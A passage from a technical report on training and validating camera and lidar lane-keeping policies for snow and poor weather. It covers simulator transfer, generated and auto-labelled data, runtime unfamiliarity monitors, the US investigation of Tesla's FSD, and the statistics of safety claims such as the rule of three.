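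The teacher only has to steer in the weather it was trained on, while the student is trained to match the teacher's output in another. Khan and colleagues had translation networks for only 10 of the 14 target weathers, so the other four test whether the benefit extends to weathers without one. They tested the steering networks in a different town, starting just before a bend, and measured the share of time that the car stayed in its lane. The table averages their results by group. The last column is for a network trained with steering labels from all 15 weathers.

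| Test weather | Teacher | Student | Labels for all weathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled weather | 92% | 94% | 100% |
| Ten weathers with repainted images | 52% | 81% | 98% |
| Four weathers without them | 70% | 87% | 99% |
| All fifteen | 59% | 84% | 98% |

The student kept to its lane much more than the teacher did, even in the four weathers without repainted images. Those four weathers probably resemble some of the other ten, since CARLA's presets combine a few levels of cloud, water and rain with two positions of the sun. The student's worst result was 58%, in hard rain at sunset, where Liang and colleagues' policy also had the most trouble.

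The student did worse than the network with all the labels partly because only that network had trained in the test town. Even in the labelled weather, where no transfer was needed, the student was 6 percentage points behind.

CARLA also makes label transfer easier than in reality. Khan and colleagues assume that an image's steering angle stays correct after the image is repainted. This is true in the simulator, where the autopilot takes the same line in all weather and rain does not affect grip. Their results therefore show how well a network can learn a new appearance when the correct steering stays the same.

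### Generated snow with dry-road steering

Current driving world models can produce whole videos instead of single repainted images. *HelloWorld* (2026), for example, presents a 2-billion-parameter model that generates matching views from several cameras, along with geometric sensor data. These models can learn what snow looks like from video without steering data, such as internet dashcam footage.

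*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) measures how much generated clips help a policy that predicts the car's path. The team trained the policy on 30,000 to 135,000 real four-second clips (about 33 to 150 hours), with and without generated clips. Adding the generated clips reduced the offline path error at every dataset size. The clips added several kinds of variety at once, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from weather.

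*FrozenDrive* (2026) trained separate driving models for night and rain, randomly replacing ordinary nuScenes scenes with generated versions in the chosen condition during training. It evaluated each model on 12 real scenes, about four minutes of driving. The generator can also produce snow from a text description, but nuScenes has no real snow to test the result on.

Road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for steering a real car. Further training on artificially altered images enabled a network to cope with real water, dirt and glare, none of which changed the correct path along the street.

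Snow is different because it changes the correct steering. A dry recording edited to look snowy keeps its dry-road steering label, which teaches the policy to steer out of the wheel tracks in the snow. A generator may also put the tracks in a different place in each video, which would make the labels inconsistent.

Repainting a dry-road video to look snowy also leaves the car's motion unchanged. Suppose the original driver took a bend with a 100-metre radius at 80 km/h. This requires a friction coefficient of about 0.5, but packed snow may provide only 0.2. The repainted video then shows the car following a snowy bend at a speed that would make a real car slide out of it. If the policy also controls speed, it learns to enter such bends much too fast.

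Engineers can remove some of these errors by discarding clips in which the car corners harder than snow allows and redrawing the target path to follow the tracks. But they still need measurements from real winter roads to know where the tracks should run and how much drivers slow down. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how to assess the safety of training on synthetic data alone as an open research problem.

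### Labelling snowy roads from the car's own path

When a car drives on real snow, we know the strip of road it covers is drivable. Alamikkotervo, Ojala and colleagues (2023) used this in *TADAP* to label winter images automatically. For each image, they took the car's positions over the next 50 metres from satellite navigation and inertial sensors and drew that strip into the image. They then looked for other parts of the image that resembled it.

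To compare them, they used DINOv2, a large vision model that learned from images without human labels. It divides the image into small squares and describes each with 1,536 numbers. The similarity between a square's features f and the average features m of the driven strip is

similarity = (f · m) / (‖f‖ × ‖m‖)

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The program marks similar squares as road, then repeats the comparison with the features of the whole marked area, which helps it find other lanes. A final step sharpens the edges.

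The team trained a small network on these labels and compared its output with hand-drawn road areas. They calculated the score by dividing the area that both marked as road by the area that either marked. The network scored 88.1%, compared with 78.5% for the best earlier method of this type. All the data came from two days in February 2023. The team chose test images at random and excluded from training only the ten frames (2.5 seconds) before and after each one. The test therefore measures performance in familiar snow, and the score could be lower after another snowfall.

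The labels sometimes included pavements, and in the countryside the road's shoulder, because snow made them look like the road. Alamikkotervo, Toikka and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory-based Road Autolabeling with Lidar-Camera Fusion in Winter Conditions*, added lidar to address this. Snowbanks usually stand higher than a ploughed road, so the program scores each lidar point by its height H above the driven path:

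score = e^(−(H / 0.1)²)

With H in metres, a point 5 cm above the path scores 0.78 and a point 20 cm above it scores 0.02. The program also checks for steep rises between neighbouring points, and averages both lidar scores with the camera similarity. Labels from the camera alone scored 83.0%, compared with 90.1% for the complete method.

A network trained on these labels needs only a camera when it runs. On road sections it had not trained on, it scored 90.7%, compared with 89.7% for the same network trained on 200 hand-labelled images. Training on the automatic labels gave better results in the countryside (91.9% against 88.8%) and slightly worse results in the suburbs (89.7% against 90.5%). Training on more hand-labelled images might give better results than the automatic labels did. The method also assumes that the road is lower than its surroundings, which is false if the road runs along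 an embankment.

Neither study tested steering. A map of the drivable area shows where a car can go but not which line to take within it, and confusing the shoulder with the road is a serious error for lane keeping. The driven path is more useful because a policy that outputs a path can train on it directly, including the driver's choice to stay in the wheel tracks, if the positions are accurate to a few centimetres. The road labels could help engineers check that the policy's path stays on the road. This approach reduces labelling work but still requires people to drive in the snow.

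### Features from large pretrained models

DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, and they probably included many snowy scenes. Engineers can leave such a model unchanged and train only a small policy on its features:

π(x) = h(φ(x))

φ is the pretrained model and h is the small part that learns to steer. If φ describes a snowy road edge in nearly the same way as a dry one, h can steer correctly in snow after training only on dry roads.

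*See Less, Drive Better* tested this idea by training policies on rural roads in dry summer daylight and evaluating them in other seasons, weather, surroundings and times of day. Policies with pretrained features generally did better than a convolutional network trained without them. This supports the idea for changes in appearance, although the features may have helped with the new surroundings as much as with the weather.

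*Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking* (2025) uses DINOv2 to help a parking system handle changes in weather without collecting more data. It describes training on diverse weather as the most effective approach, but gives cost as the reason for seeking an alternative.

Features that hardly change with the weather may also leave out information a policy needs to slow down in snow and follow the wheel tracks. If φ gives a snowy road and a dry road the same features, h cannot treat them differently, even if engineers later add snowy recordings. If φ does distinguish them, a policy trained only on dry roads receives unfamiliar features in snow, and its output may be wrong. Pretrained features can reduce the number of snowy recordings a policy needs, but they don't contain information about how people drive on snow.

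### Practice in simulation

In a simulator, a policy can practise returning to the road after its own mistakes. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a policy this way without using human paths as targets. Their simulator draws vehicles as boxes and lane lines as thin strips, which makes it fast enough to compute about 50,000 driving steps per second on one graphics processor. Training has three stages:

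1. A teacher policy, which receives the exact positions of everything around it, learns by trial and error over 25 billion steps.
2. A student policy, which receives only the drawn images, controls every vehicle in the scene. In each situation that it reaches, it learns to copy the path the teacher would take.
3. The team adapts the student to real cameras with pairs of images, each made up of a photograph and a drawing of the same scene. Only the part that processes images changes, until it produces similar features for both.

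In a photorealistic simulator built from real recordings, this policy scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained by behaviour cloning. On another benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, the simulator-trained policy had a lane-keeping score of 60.2 when the car started from a displaced position, compared with 50.1 for the cloned one. From ordinary positions its score was slightly lower, at 91.8 compared with 94.0.

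Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified world cannot represent weather or lighting. Real weather first enters training in the third stage, so if all the photographs show dry roads, the policy's image processing adapts only to dry roads. Adding snow would require snowy photographs and the positions of lanes and vehicles, but no record of good steering. When snow hides the lane markings, the lane positions would have to come from a stored map, and positioning errors like those Aldibaja and colleagues measured in winter would put the drawn lane in the wrong place.

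More detailed simulators can include weather from the start. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes studies in the CARLA simulator that train in mild conditions, such as clear noon, and test in heavy rain or at sunset. Other studies switch between several kinds of weather during training so that the policy adapts more quickly to new conditions. Varying the weather in this way widens the range of images the policy learns from, but CARLA's weather settings don't change how well the tyres grip the road.

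Unlike repainted recordings, a simulator can also vary the friction. When a policy practises on simulated packed snow, the car runs wide, and the policy can learn to slow down before the next bend. How well this carries over to a real road depends on how closely the simulated tyres match real ones. The simulator also has to include the deeper snow beside the wheel tracks. Otherwise, a policy rewarded for holding the lane centre will learn to leave the tracks, because doing so causes no problems in the simulation.

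## Recognising unfamiliar conditions while driving

A car will eventually meet weather that its training data lack, however widely its developers record, repaint or simulate. If the car can detect this in time, it can slow down or warn the driver before its steering fails. A runtime monitor is a program that checks for such conditions while the car is driving. It calculates a score for each camera frame and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

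### Rebuilding the camera image

An autoencoder is a network made up of an encoder, which reduces an image to a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which uses that list to reconstruct the image. After training on recorded driving, it should reconstruct similar images well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unlike the recordings.

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*, built such a check into a steering network. They collected about four hours of driving around Boston in a Toyota Prius and trained the network on daytime images. It processes each frame in five steps:

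1. The encoder reduces the frame's 39,600 pixel values to 25 quantities, with a mean and a variance for each.
2. One of the 25 is the curvature of the car's path, which the team trained to match the human driver's. This is the steering output.
3. The program draws 20 random samples of the 25 quantities, and the decoder turns each sample into an image.
4. For every pixel, the program takes the difference between the real value and the average rebuilt value, and divides it by the standard deviation of the rebuilt values. The average over all pixels is the frame's score, D.
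5. If D is above the threshold, the frame counts as unfamiliar.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.6 and the decoder's rebuilt images average 0.5 there. The pixel adds 1 to the sum if the rebuilt values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10 if the standard deviation is 0.01. The same error therefore counts for more where the rebuilt values vary less.

The team set the threshold so that 95% of the training frames fell below it and the monitor flagged the other 5%. The monitor also flagged 97% of frames recorded at night and every frame from a camera with a white-balance fault. At 30 frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate averages 1.5 false alarms every second, so a practical system would have to combine many frames before warning anyone. The rate on new daytime journeys could be higher, because networks usually reconstruct unseen images less accurately.

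Amini and colleagues did not report how well the network steered at night. Their 97% shows that the monitor can tell night from day, but not that it can predict bad steering.

### Alarms before simulated failures

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) tested whether alarms come before failures. They trained three steering networks, including a copy of the first PilotNet, on sunny driving in a simulator made by the online school Udacity. The networks then drove three tracks in sun, rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. Leaving the track or hitting something counted as a failure. The team's monitor, SelfOracle, scored each frame by the mean squared difference between its pixels and those of an autoencoder's reconstruction.

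To choose a threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors in sunny weather. Their example has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 15/392 = 0.038. If engineers accept a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065, because 1% of the area under the curve lies above that value.

SelfOracle compares the average of several recent errors with the threshold, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm. If it averages over four frames, three errors of 0.04 and one of 0.12 give 0.06, which is too low for an alarm. A second error of 0.12 in place of one of the 0.04s raises the average to 0.08, which triggers the alarm.

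The table shows results for the team's best-known version, which uses a variational autoencoder like that of Amini and colleagues. The rates are for stretches of about three seconds, and an alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it came at least four seconds before the failure.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in sun | False alarms in changed conditions | Alarms that preceded a failure |
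|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports a 77% detection rate with a 1% false-alarm rate, but its detailed results give a false-alarm rate of 4.6% in sunny weather at the same threshold. An hour contains 1,200 three-second stretches, so 4.6% would mean about 55 false alarms per hour of familiar driving, which few drivers would tolerate. The stricter setting causes only two or three false alarms an hour but misses 44% of failures.

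In changed conditions, 72% of the alarms at the looser setting did not precede a failure. Many probably did detect unfamiliar weather, but the car stayed on the road. Unfamiliar conditions are therefore not always unsafe. The Estonian lidar policies are a real example, since they drove much better at night than on snow despite having trained on neither.

False alarms would make up an even larger share of all alarms on ordinary roads. In these simulations, a failure followed about 6% of the stretches. If a failure followed only one stretch in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the alarms from a monitor with a detection rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6% would be correct.

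### When several networks disagree

A monitor can also examine the steering output instead of the image. Engineers train several copies of the same network on the same recordings, from different random starting values. The copies should agree on familiar images, because training pushed them all towards the driver's action, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones. The variance of their steering angles measures this disagreement. Angles of 2, 3 and 4 degrees have a variance of 0.7, while angles of −6, 3 and 12 degrees have the same average but a variance of 54.

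*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared this method with SelfOracle in the same simulator. The networks had trained only in sunshine. The table gives the results for moderate rain, fog and snow.

| Time before failure | Ten networks: failures predicted | Ten networks: correct alarms | SelfOracle: failures predicted | SelfOracle: correct alarms |
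|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| 2 seconds | 98% | 100% | 91% | 47% |
| 3 seconds | 79% | 89% | 62% | 33% |

In more extreme weather and darkness, a group of ten networks predicted every failure up to three seconds ahead, but only 42% to 43% of its alarms were correct, compared with 70% to 73% for SelfOracle. Only a group of 50 networks predicted every failure without a false alarm. Grewal and colleagues conclude that groups of networks do better under all conditions, but in the extreme set only the largest group did.

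Ten copies of their small network took less than 5 milliseconds per image. Running ten copies of a driving model with hundreds of millions of parameters is much more demanding. Aich and colleagues found that separate networks gave a better measure of uncertainty than switching off units at random, but they still consider random switching more efficient for large models.

Networks can also agree on a wrong estimate. In the earlier example, a snowbank shifted the apparent road edge by 40 cm. Suppose three networks rely on the lane markings for 10%, 15% and 20% of their estimates and on the apparent edge for the rest. Their errors are 36, 34 and 32 cm. The standard deviation is less than 2 cm, which would suggest a reliable estimate, but the average error is 34 cm. All three learned to rely mostly on the road edge because they trained on the same dry roads.

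Both kinds of monitor could fail in thick fog. If the image is almost uniformly grey, the networks may all output the most common action in the recordings, which is to drive straight ahead. An autoencoder may also reconstruct such an image with little error because it contains so little detail. If the steering network outputs only an angle, its output does not indicate how reliable that angle is.

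### Distance from the recorded images

Feature distance can reveal gaps in a dataset before anyone drives, and it can also score how unfamiliar each new frame is during driving. Comparing every frame with millions of recorded images is slow, so engineers may prefer to summarise the recordings. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested several ways of doing this with features from large pretrained models. The fastest method scores a new image by the similarity between its features and the average features of the recordings. Alamikkotervo and colleagues used the same formula to recognise snowy road.

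A high score means that the image resembles the average, which can be misleading. Suppose half of the recorded images have features pointing in one direction and the other half have features at right angles to it, as day and night images might. The average then points at 45 degrees to each. A new image whose features point the same way as the average scores 1, although nothing like it was recorded, while each recorded image scores only 0.71.

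A Gaussian mixture model avoids this mistake by describing the recordings as several clusters, each with its own centre and spread. The new image lies far from both clusters and so gets a low density. Keser and colleagues report that pretrained features combined with density estimates detected unfamiliar images better than earlier methods did. When they discarded the images that their monitor flagged, the accuracy of a network that labels the parts of a street scene was higher on the rest, which means that the network made more errors on the flagged images, at least for that task.

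A monitor could raise fewer needless alarms by looking for unfamiliar images that also affect the policy. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a method for predicting robot failures that combines a run of unfamiliar observations with high uncertainty about the next action. The method measures unfamiliarity in the policy's own features and needs only a few successful runs for calibration. In a car, a new billboard might look unfamiliar without making the steering uncertain. But a monitor that required both signs would miss the snowbank, where the image is unfamiliar and the networks predict the same wrong action.

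It is also unclear how much a monitor gains from access to a network's internal features. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained monitors to predict when a path planner would make a large error, and compared them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A monitor that used the planner's internal features reached 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. These monitors learned from labelled failures, which a team would not have for weather it had never recorded.

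### Visibility and slipperiness in the ROADVIEW project

A car can estimate how far it can see and how much grip the road offers, instead of judging whether an image is unfamiliar. The European research project ROADVIEW developed estimators for both visibility and grip. It had 15 partners in seven countries and a budget of €9.7 million, and it presented its final results in Roding, Germany, on 19 August 2026, according to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026).

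CORDIS's *Robust Automated Driving in Extreme Weather*, the project's official report for the period to August 2025, describes a decision-making system that adjusts navigation and speed. The system uses results from a visibility estimator, which assesses conditions around the vehicle from its own sensors, and a slipperiness estimator, which assesses the grip of the road ahead. The project also built tools that find blurred or overexposed areas in camera images and noise in lidar and radar data.

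Visibility and grip matter together because a car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. If V is that distance, t the delay before braking and μ the friction coefficient, a safe speed v on a level road satisfies

v × t + v² / (2μg) ≤ V

With 50 metres of visibility and a one-second delay, the limit is about 76 km/h for μ = 0.8 and 44 km/h for μ = 0.2. The weather hall in Roding can produce fog that cuts visibility to about 7 metres, where the limit would be 19 km/h even on a road with good grip. ROADVIEW's own speed controller may use a different rule.

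Researchers took the system to Lapland in January 2026. The National Land Survey of Finland's *Autonomous vehicles passed Lapland's winter test* describes a machine-vision model that estimates slipperiness from camera images, based on the thickness of the water, snow and ice. This could let a car slow down before it reaches a slippery stretch, whereas wheel slip can be measured only after the tyres have started to slide.

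The National Land Survey reports that all the technologies passed their tests, but gives no error rates for the slipperiness estimates. A camera-based estimator also depends on the surfaces in its training data, and may misclassify clear ice as wet asphalt. The test car carries a separate optical slipperiness sensor that could check the camera's estimates. Heikki Hyyti, a senior researcher at the Survey, says bright weather and low sun are problems that still need study. The same conditions caused problems for the Finnish steering networks in 2020.

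### How far the car travels before a driver takes over

An alarm helps only if the driver has time to act on it. The time needed depends on whether the driver is already watching the road with hands on the wheel, or has to look up and work out what is wrong. For assumed takeover times of 1.5, 3 and 6 seconds, the table gives the distance the car covers before the driver acts. The last two columns show how much further it would travel while braking as hard as the tyres allow.

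| Speed | 1.5 s | 3 s | 6 s | Braking, dry road (μ = 0.8) | Braking, packed snow (μ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 42 m | 83 m | 12 m | 49 m |
| 80 km/h | 33 m | 67 m | 133 m | 31 m | 126 m |
| 110 km/h | 46 m | 92 m | 183 m | 59 m | 238 m |

Based on earlier studies in the same simulator, Grewal and colleagues treat three seconds as enough for a driver to prevent a failure at 30 mph (48 km/h). At that speed, the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds. At 110 km/h in fog with 100 metres of visibility, a driver who needs three seconds to respond has 8 metres left to stop for an obstacle that has just come into view.

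Steering errors leave even less time. In the earlier example, a car at 72 km/h with a heading error of 1 degree reached the lane edge in 2.4 seconds. An alarm when the error began would be too late for a driver who needed three seconds, so the monitor has to react to the conditions before the steering goes wrong. The car could also begin to slow down as soon as the monitor detected a possible problem. A false alarm would then cause a short delay instead of an unnecessary handover, although sudden braking in traffic has its own dangers.

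### Production cars that give no warning

Many production cars have a dashboard symbol that shows whether the lane-keeping system detects the lane. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this symbol reflects what the system can detect. The study used 39,800 seconds of difficult driving in 13 car models from Toyota, Lexus, Hyundai and Honda. At the same time, a separate camera device running openpilot's vision model recorded that model's confidence in the lane markings.

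The team could not know for certain whether the markings were detectable in each second, so they estimated this from the pattern of agreement among the dashboard status, openpilot's confidence and the driver's steering force. By this estimate, the cars reported only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to detect. In half of the periods when openpilot had low confidence for at least two seconds, the car never reported a problem.

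Honda's status missed 10% of these periods, though the data come from a single model. Toyota's missed 50% and Hyundai's 54%. Better reporting is therefore possible with production equipment.

Across all makes, there were 216 seconds per hour when the status showed a detected lane but openpilot's confidence was low. Drivers were already steering in 78% of those seconds, so for about 47 seconds per hour the car was probably steering itself without a warning. The car's position in the lane then varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected the lane.

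These figures describe difficult driving rather than an average journey. The recordings came partly from rental cars around Tampa, Florida, in mid-2024, so they are weak evidence about snow. The method also assumes that errors in the three signals are independent. Glare could blind the factory camera and openpilot's camera at the same time, and the problem might then not show up in the estimate.

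### The US investigation of Tesla

A federal investigation into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, also concerns late warnings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened it on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA closed this preliminary stage on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and opened an engineering analysis the same day.

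The preliminary stage covered an estimated 2.4 million cars. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the American site Electrek, says about 3.2 million are now under investigation. It describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

NHTSA counts nine crashes, one of which killed a person in November 2023. Citing Reuters, FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) reports that officials are examining six more. In 2021, when Tesla began to phase out radar, it introduced software to detect poor camera visibility. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. At 110 km/h, a one-second warning would leave the driver only 31 metres to react.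 Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. There may have been more than nine relevant crashes, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them all consistently.

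NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla for the times between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the handover to the driver. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether they caused the system to miss more real problems. SelfOracle's two thresholds show the same trade-off. The letter also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

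Tesla says drivers must supervise FSD and be ready to intervene, and it states in a footnote on its website that the system does not make the car autonomous. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the effect of glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released this change or which cars had it. In the July letter, Tesla was asked whether several public statements are accurate, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

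The published files concern whether FSD recognises poor visibility and warns the driver in time. They do not attribute the crashes to weather missing from the recordings used to train its driving. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used for the software that detects poor visibility, but does not ask this about the steering. A driving network trained on thousands of foggy journeys could still lack a reliable way to warn the driver when its cameras no longer show the road.

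Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer and could request an extension. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no recall, closing decision or public reply.

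## What safety claims the recordings can support

Before people use a lane-keeping system, its developer has to make a safety argument, which is a chain of claims, each with its own evidence, that leads to a conclusion about risk. A reliable warning in fog, which NHTSA asked Tesla about, is one part of this argument. The conclusion might be that the car leaves its lane by mistake less than once per 10,000 km in the conditions it is meant for. This target is lenient, since someone who drives 15,000 km a year could have an unintended lane departure every eight months. Even so, recordings of human driving can support only some of the claims needed to show that a car meets it.

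### From stated conditions to monitoring after release

The argument starts with an operational design domain whose limits a person or a sensor can check, such as "snowfall with at least 500 metres of visibility, on ploughed two-lane roads with visible wheel tracks, in daylight, at up to 60 km/h". "Light winter weather" is too vague to test. The evidence for this step is a list of measurable limits, along with weather and road records that show how often the intended roads are within them. Waymo (2022) describes using its weather research in this way, to compare how its cars perform in rain, snow and fog and to inform their operational design domains.

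The next claim is that the training data cover the stated conditions. Recordings are the right evidence for this if the developer counts separate storms, dates and roads in each condition cell as well as frames. The labels must also suit the conditions, so images of snowy roads must be labelled with the path people drive on snow. Good coverage makes it plausible that the policy could have learned to steer in those conditions, but tests are needed to show whether it did.

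To measure performance in each condition, developers need to test the policy in closed-loop driving, on roads and days they kept out of training, with a definition of failure they fixed beforehand. The definition can change the result a great deal. For the first lidar policy that Tampuu and colleagues tested, interventions per kilometre rose about tenfold from autumn to snow, but the share of time the policy spent more than a metre from a human driver's path rose only from 0.42% to 0.94%. Their rule for counting interventions also left out some close calls. If the policy happened to turn the wheel the same way as the safety driver at the same moment, the driver applied no force and the team counted no intervention.

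A car can also leave its stated conditions while it is driving, for example when it climbs from a wet valley into snow. Let u be the share of distance that it drives outside its domain without noticing, and λ the number of lane departures per kilometre. Then

departures per km = (1 − u) × λ_inside + u × λ_outside

Suppose the policy meets the target inside its domain (λ_inside = 0.0001) but leaves the lane every 10 km in snow (λ_outside = 0.1). If 2% of its distance is in snow and the monitor misses a tenth of that, u is 0.002. The total is about 0.0003, or three departures per 10,000 km, two of them in snow, outside the system's domain. The evidence for this link is the monitor's miss rate and delay, measured on real changes of weather, including slow ones.

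Finally, the developer needs to monitor the system after release, because roads, sensors and traffic change, and so does the policy each time it is retrained. Its logs need to record the weather, road surface and software version for every failure, as well as the distance driven without one. The developer should decide in advance what failure rate would make it withdraw the system from a given condition, because after a run of failures it will be easy to find reasons to wait for more data.

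### One average for two kinds of weather

A developer might be tempted to replace all the separate performance figures with one average. The first Estonian lidar policy shows why this is a bad idea. It needed 2 interventions in 8.44 km in autumn and 19 in 8.08 km on snow, which is 0.237 and 2.35 per kilometre. If 10% of its distance is in snow, the expected number of interventions per 100 km is

90 × 0.237 + 10 × 2.35 = 21.3 + 23.5 = 44.8

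The average distance between interventions was 4.2 km in autumn and 425 metres on snow. If a tenth of the driving were on snow, about 52% of the interventions would happen there. The overall average would be one intervention every 2.2 km, which is not representative of either season.

The average distance per intervention also depends on where the car drove. It was 787 metres across the two test drives, which covered almost as much distance on snow as in autumn. With only 2% of the distance in snow, the same policy would average 3.6 km, so a company could raise its published average by testing in warmer places, without improving the policy.

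An update can lower the average failure rate while making driving in snow worse. Suppose 10% of the distance is in snow and the rest in autumn conditions, and the failure rate in snow is ten times the autumn rate. If retraining halves the autumn rate but raises the snow rate by 20%, the overall rate falls by 13%. An engineer who looks only at the overall rate would release the update, even though it makes the car less safe for people who drive mostly in snow.

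The 52% is a rough estimate because it rests on only two interventions in autumn. If interventions are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 90%. Even at the bottom of that range, snow would account for twice its share of the distance.

### The rule of three

How far does a car have to drive in snow before anyone can say that it rarely leaves its lane there? Suppose it drives d kilometres without a failure, and let λ be its true failure rate per kilometre. If every kilometre carries the same small risk, independently of the others, the probability of getting through all of them is

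(1 − λ)^d ≈ e^(−λd)

A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λd) = 0.05, so λd = −ln 0.05 = 2.996 ≈ 3

After d kilometres without a failure, one can therefore claim a failure rate below 3/d per kilometre, a result known as the rule of three. To support a claim of fewer than one departure per 10,000 km in snow, d has to be 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 km, all driven in snow. If snow makes up 2% of ordinary driving, a fleet that doesn't seek it out will need to drive 30,000 / 0.02 = 1.5 million km to collect that much.

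A team can shorten that by driving where it snows, but not by much in calendar time. At 60 km/h, 30,000 km takes 500 hours. One car driving six hours each snowy day would need about 83 snowy days, which in many places would take several winters.

The distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 47,000 km if there is one departure and about 63,000 km if there are two. A policy also has to be much better than the claim to be likely to pass. If its true rate is one departure per 20,000 km, half the claimed rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 km without one. At one per 100,000 km, the chance is 74%.

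The rule gives very weak guarantees when applied to published road tests. An Estonian lidar policy drove 8.49 km with no interventions on one November day, which supports a claim of fewer than one intervention per 2.8 km. The policy had needed two interventions on an earlier drive in the same conditions.

The 30,000 km also supports only a claim about the average over whatever snow the car drove in. Separate claims for each of the 228 feasible condition cells in the earlier example would take 6.84 million failure-free kilometres, even if a team could choose the weather. No team will do this for every cell, so engineers have to argue that some cells are similar enough to share evidence, and they have to support that argument too, for example with tests in a few of those cells.

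### When kilometres are not independent

The derivation assumes that the failure rate is constant and that each kilometre's result is independent of the last. Neither assumption holds in snowstorms. Suppose a policy handles dry, powdery snow but keeps leaving its lane in wet snow that sticks to the lens, and that one storm in ten is wet. If a team drove all 30,000 km in three storms, there would be a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of them was wet, in which case the team would report no failures for a policy that fails in a tenth of storms.

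The team can fix this by applying the same rule to storms. To be 95% confident that fewer than one storm in ten causes trouble, the team needs n storms without trouble, where 0.9^n is at most 0.05. The smallest such n is 29, close to the 30 that the rule of three predicts. So 1,000 km in each of 30 storms is much better evidence than 10,000 km in each of three, although the total distance is the same.

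The policy also has to stay the same throughout. If engineers retrain it halfway through, the first 15,000 km were driven with a different policy. Starting again after every update would be impractical for companies that release software every few weeks. They can still count some of the earlier distance if they show that the new version steers almost identically on the old recordings, although this is only indirect evidence of how it drives.

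### Why training hours are not test distance

Distance recorded with a person steering does not count towards the 30,000 km, because the policy did not drive any of it. For example, 1,000 hours of human driving in snow at 60 km/h covers 60,000 km. If the car never left its lane in that time, that is evidence about how well people drive in snow.

Running the policy in the background while a person drives still yields only offline error. A team also cannot use the same storm for both training and testing, so if it has only a few snowstorms, it must choose which to train on and which to reserve for testing.

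Training hours can support the safety argument as evidence of coverage. They can also indirectly reduce the test distance needed, because a policy that has learned from many storms is less likely to fail in the first 500 km and force the test to restart.

### What the standards ask about data and weather

Several engineering standards cover parts of this argument. None specifies how many kilometres of driving in snow would be enough, so a developer has to choose its own target and justify it.

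ISO 34503 (2023) is a vocabulary for describing an operational design domain. It sorts conditions into scenery, environment and moving objects. Falling snow counts as environment, while snow lying on the road counts as scenery because it is a state of the driving surface. This division is sensible for lane keeping, since the road can be harder to drive on a clear day after a storm than during the storm itself. A developer who specifies only "no snowfall" has not excluded snow-covered roads.

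ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when low sun blinds a camera or a network follows a snowbank instead of the lane. Its term for the circumstances that set off such behaviour is "triggering conditions". It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. Developers following it reduce the known hazards and look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A list of weather types helps with the known hazards, but for the unknown ones a developer needs varied real-world driving and some version of the rule of three.

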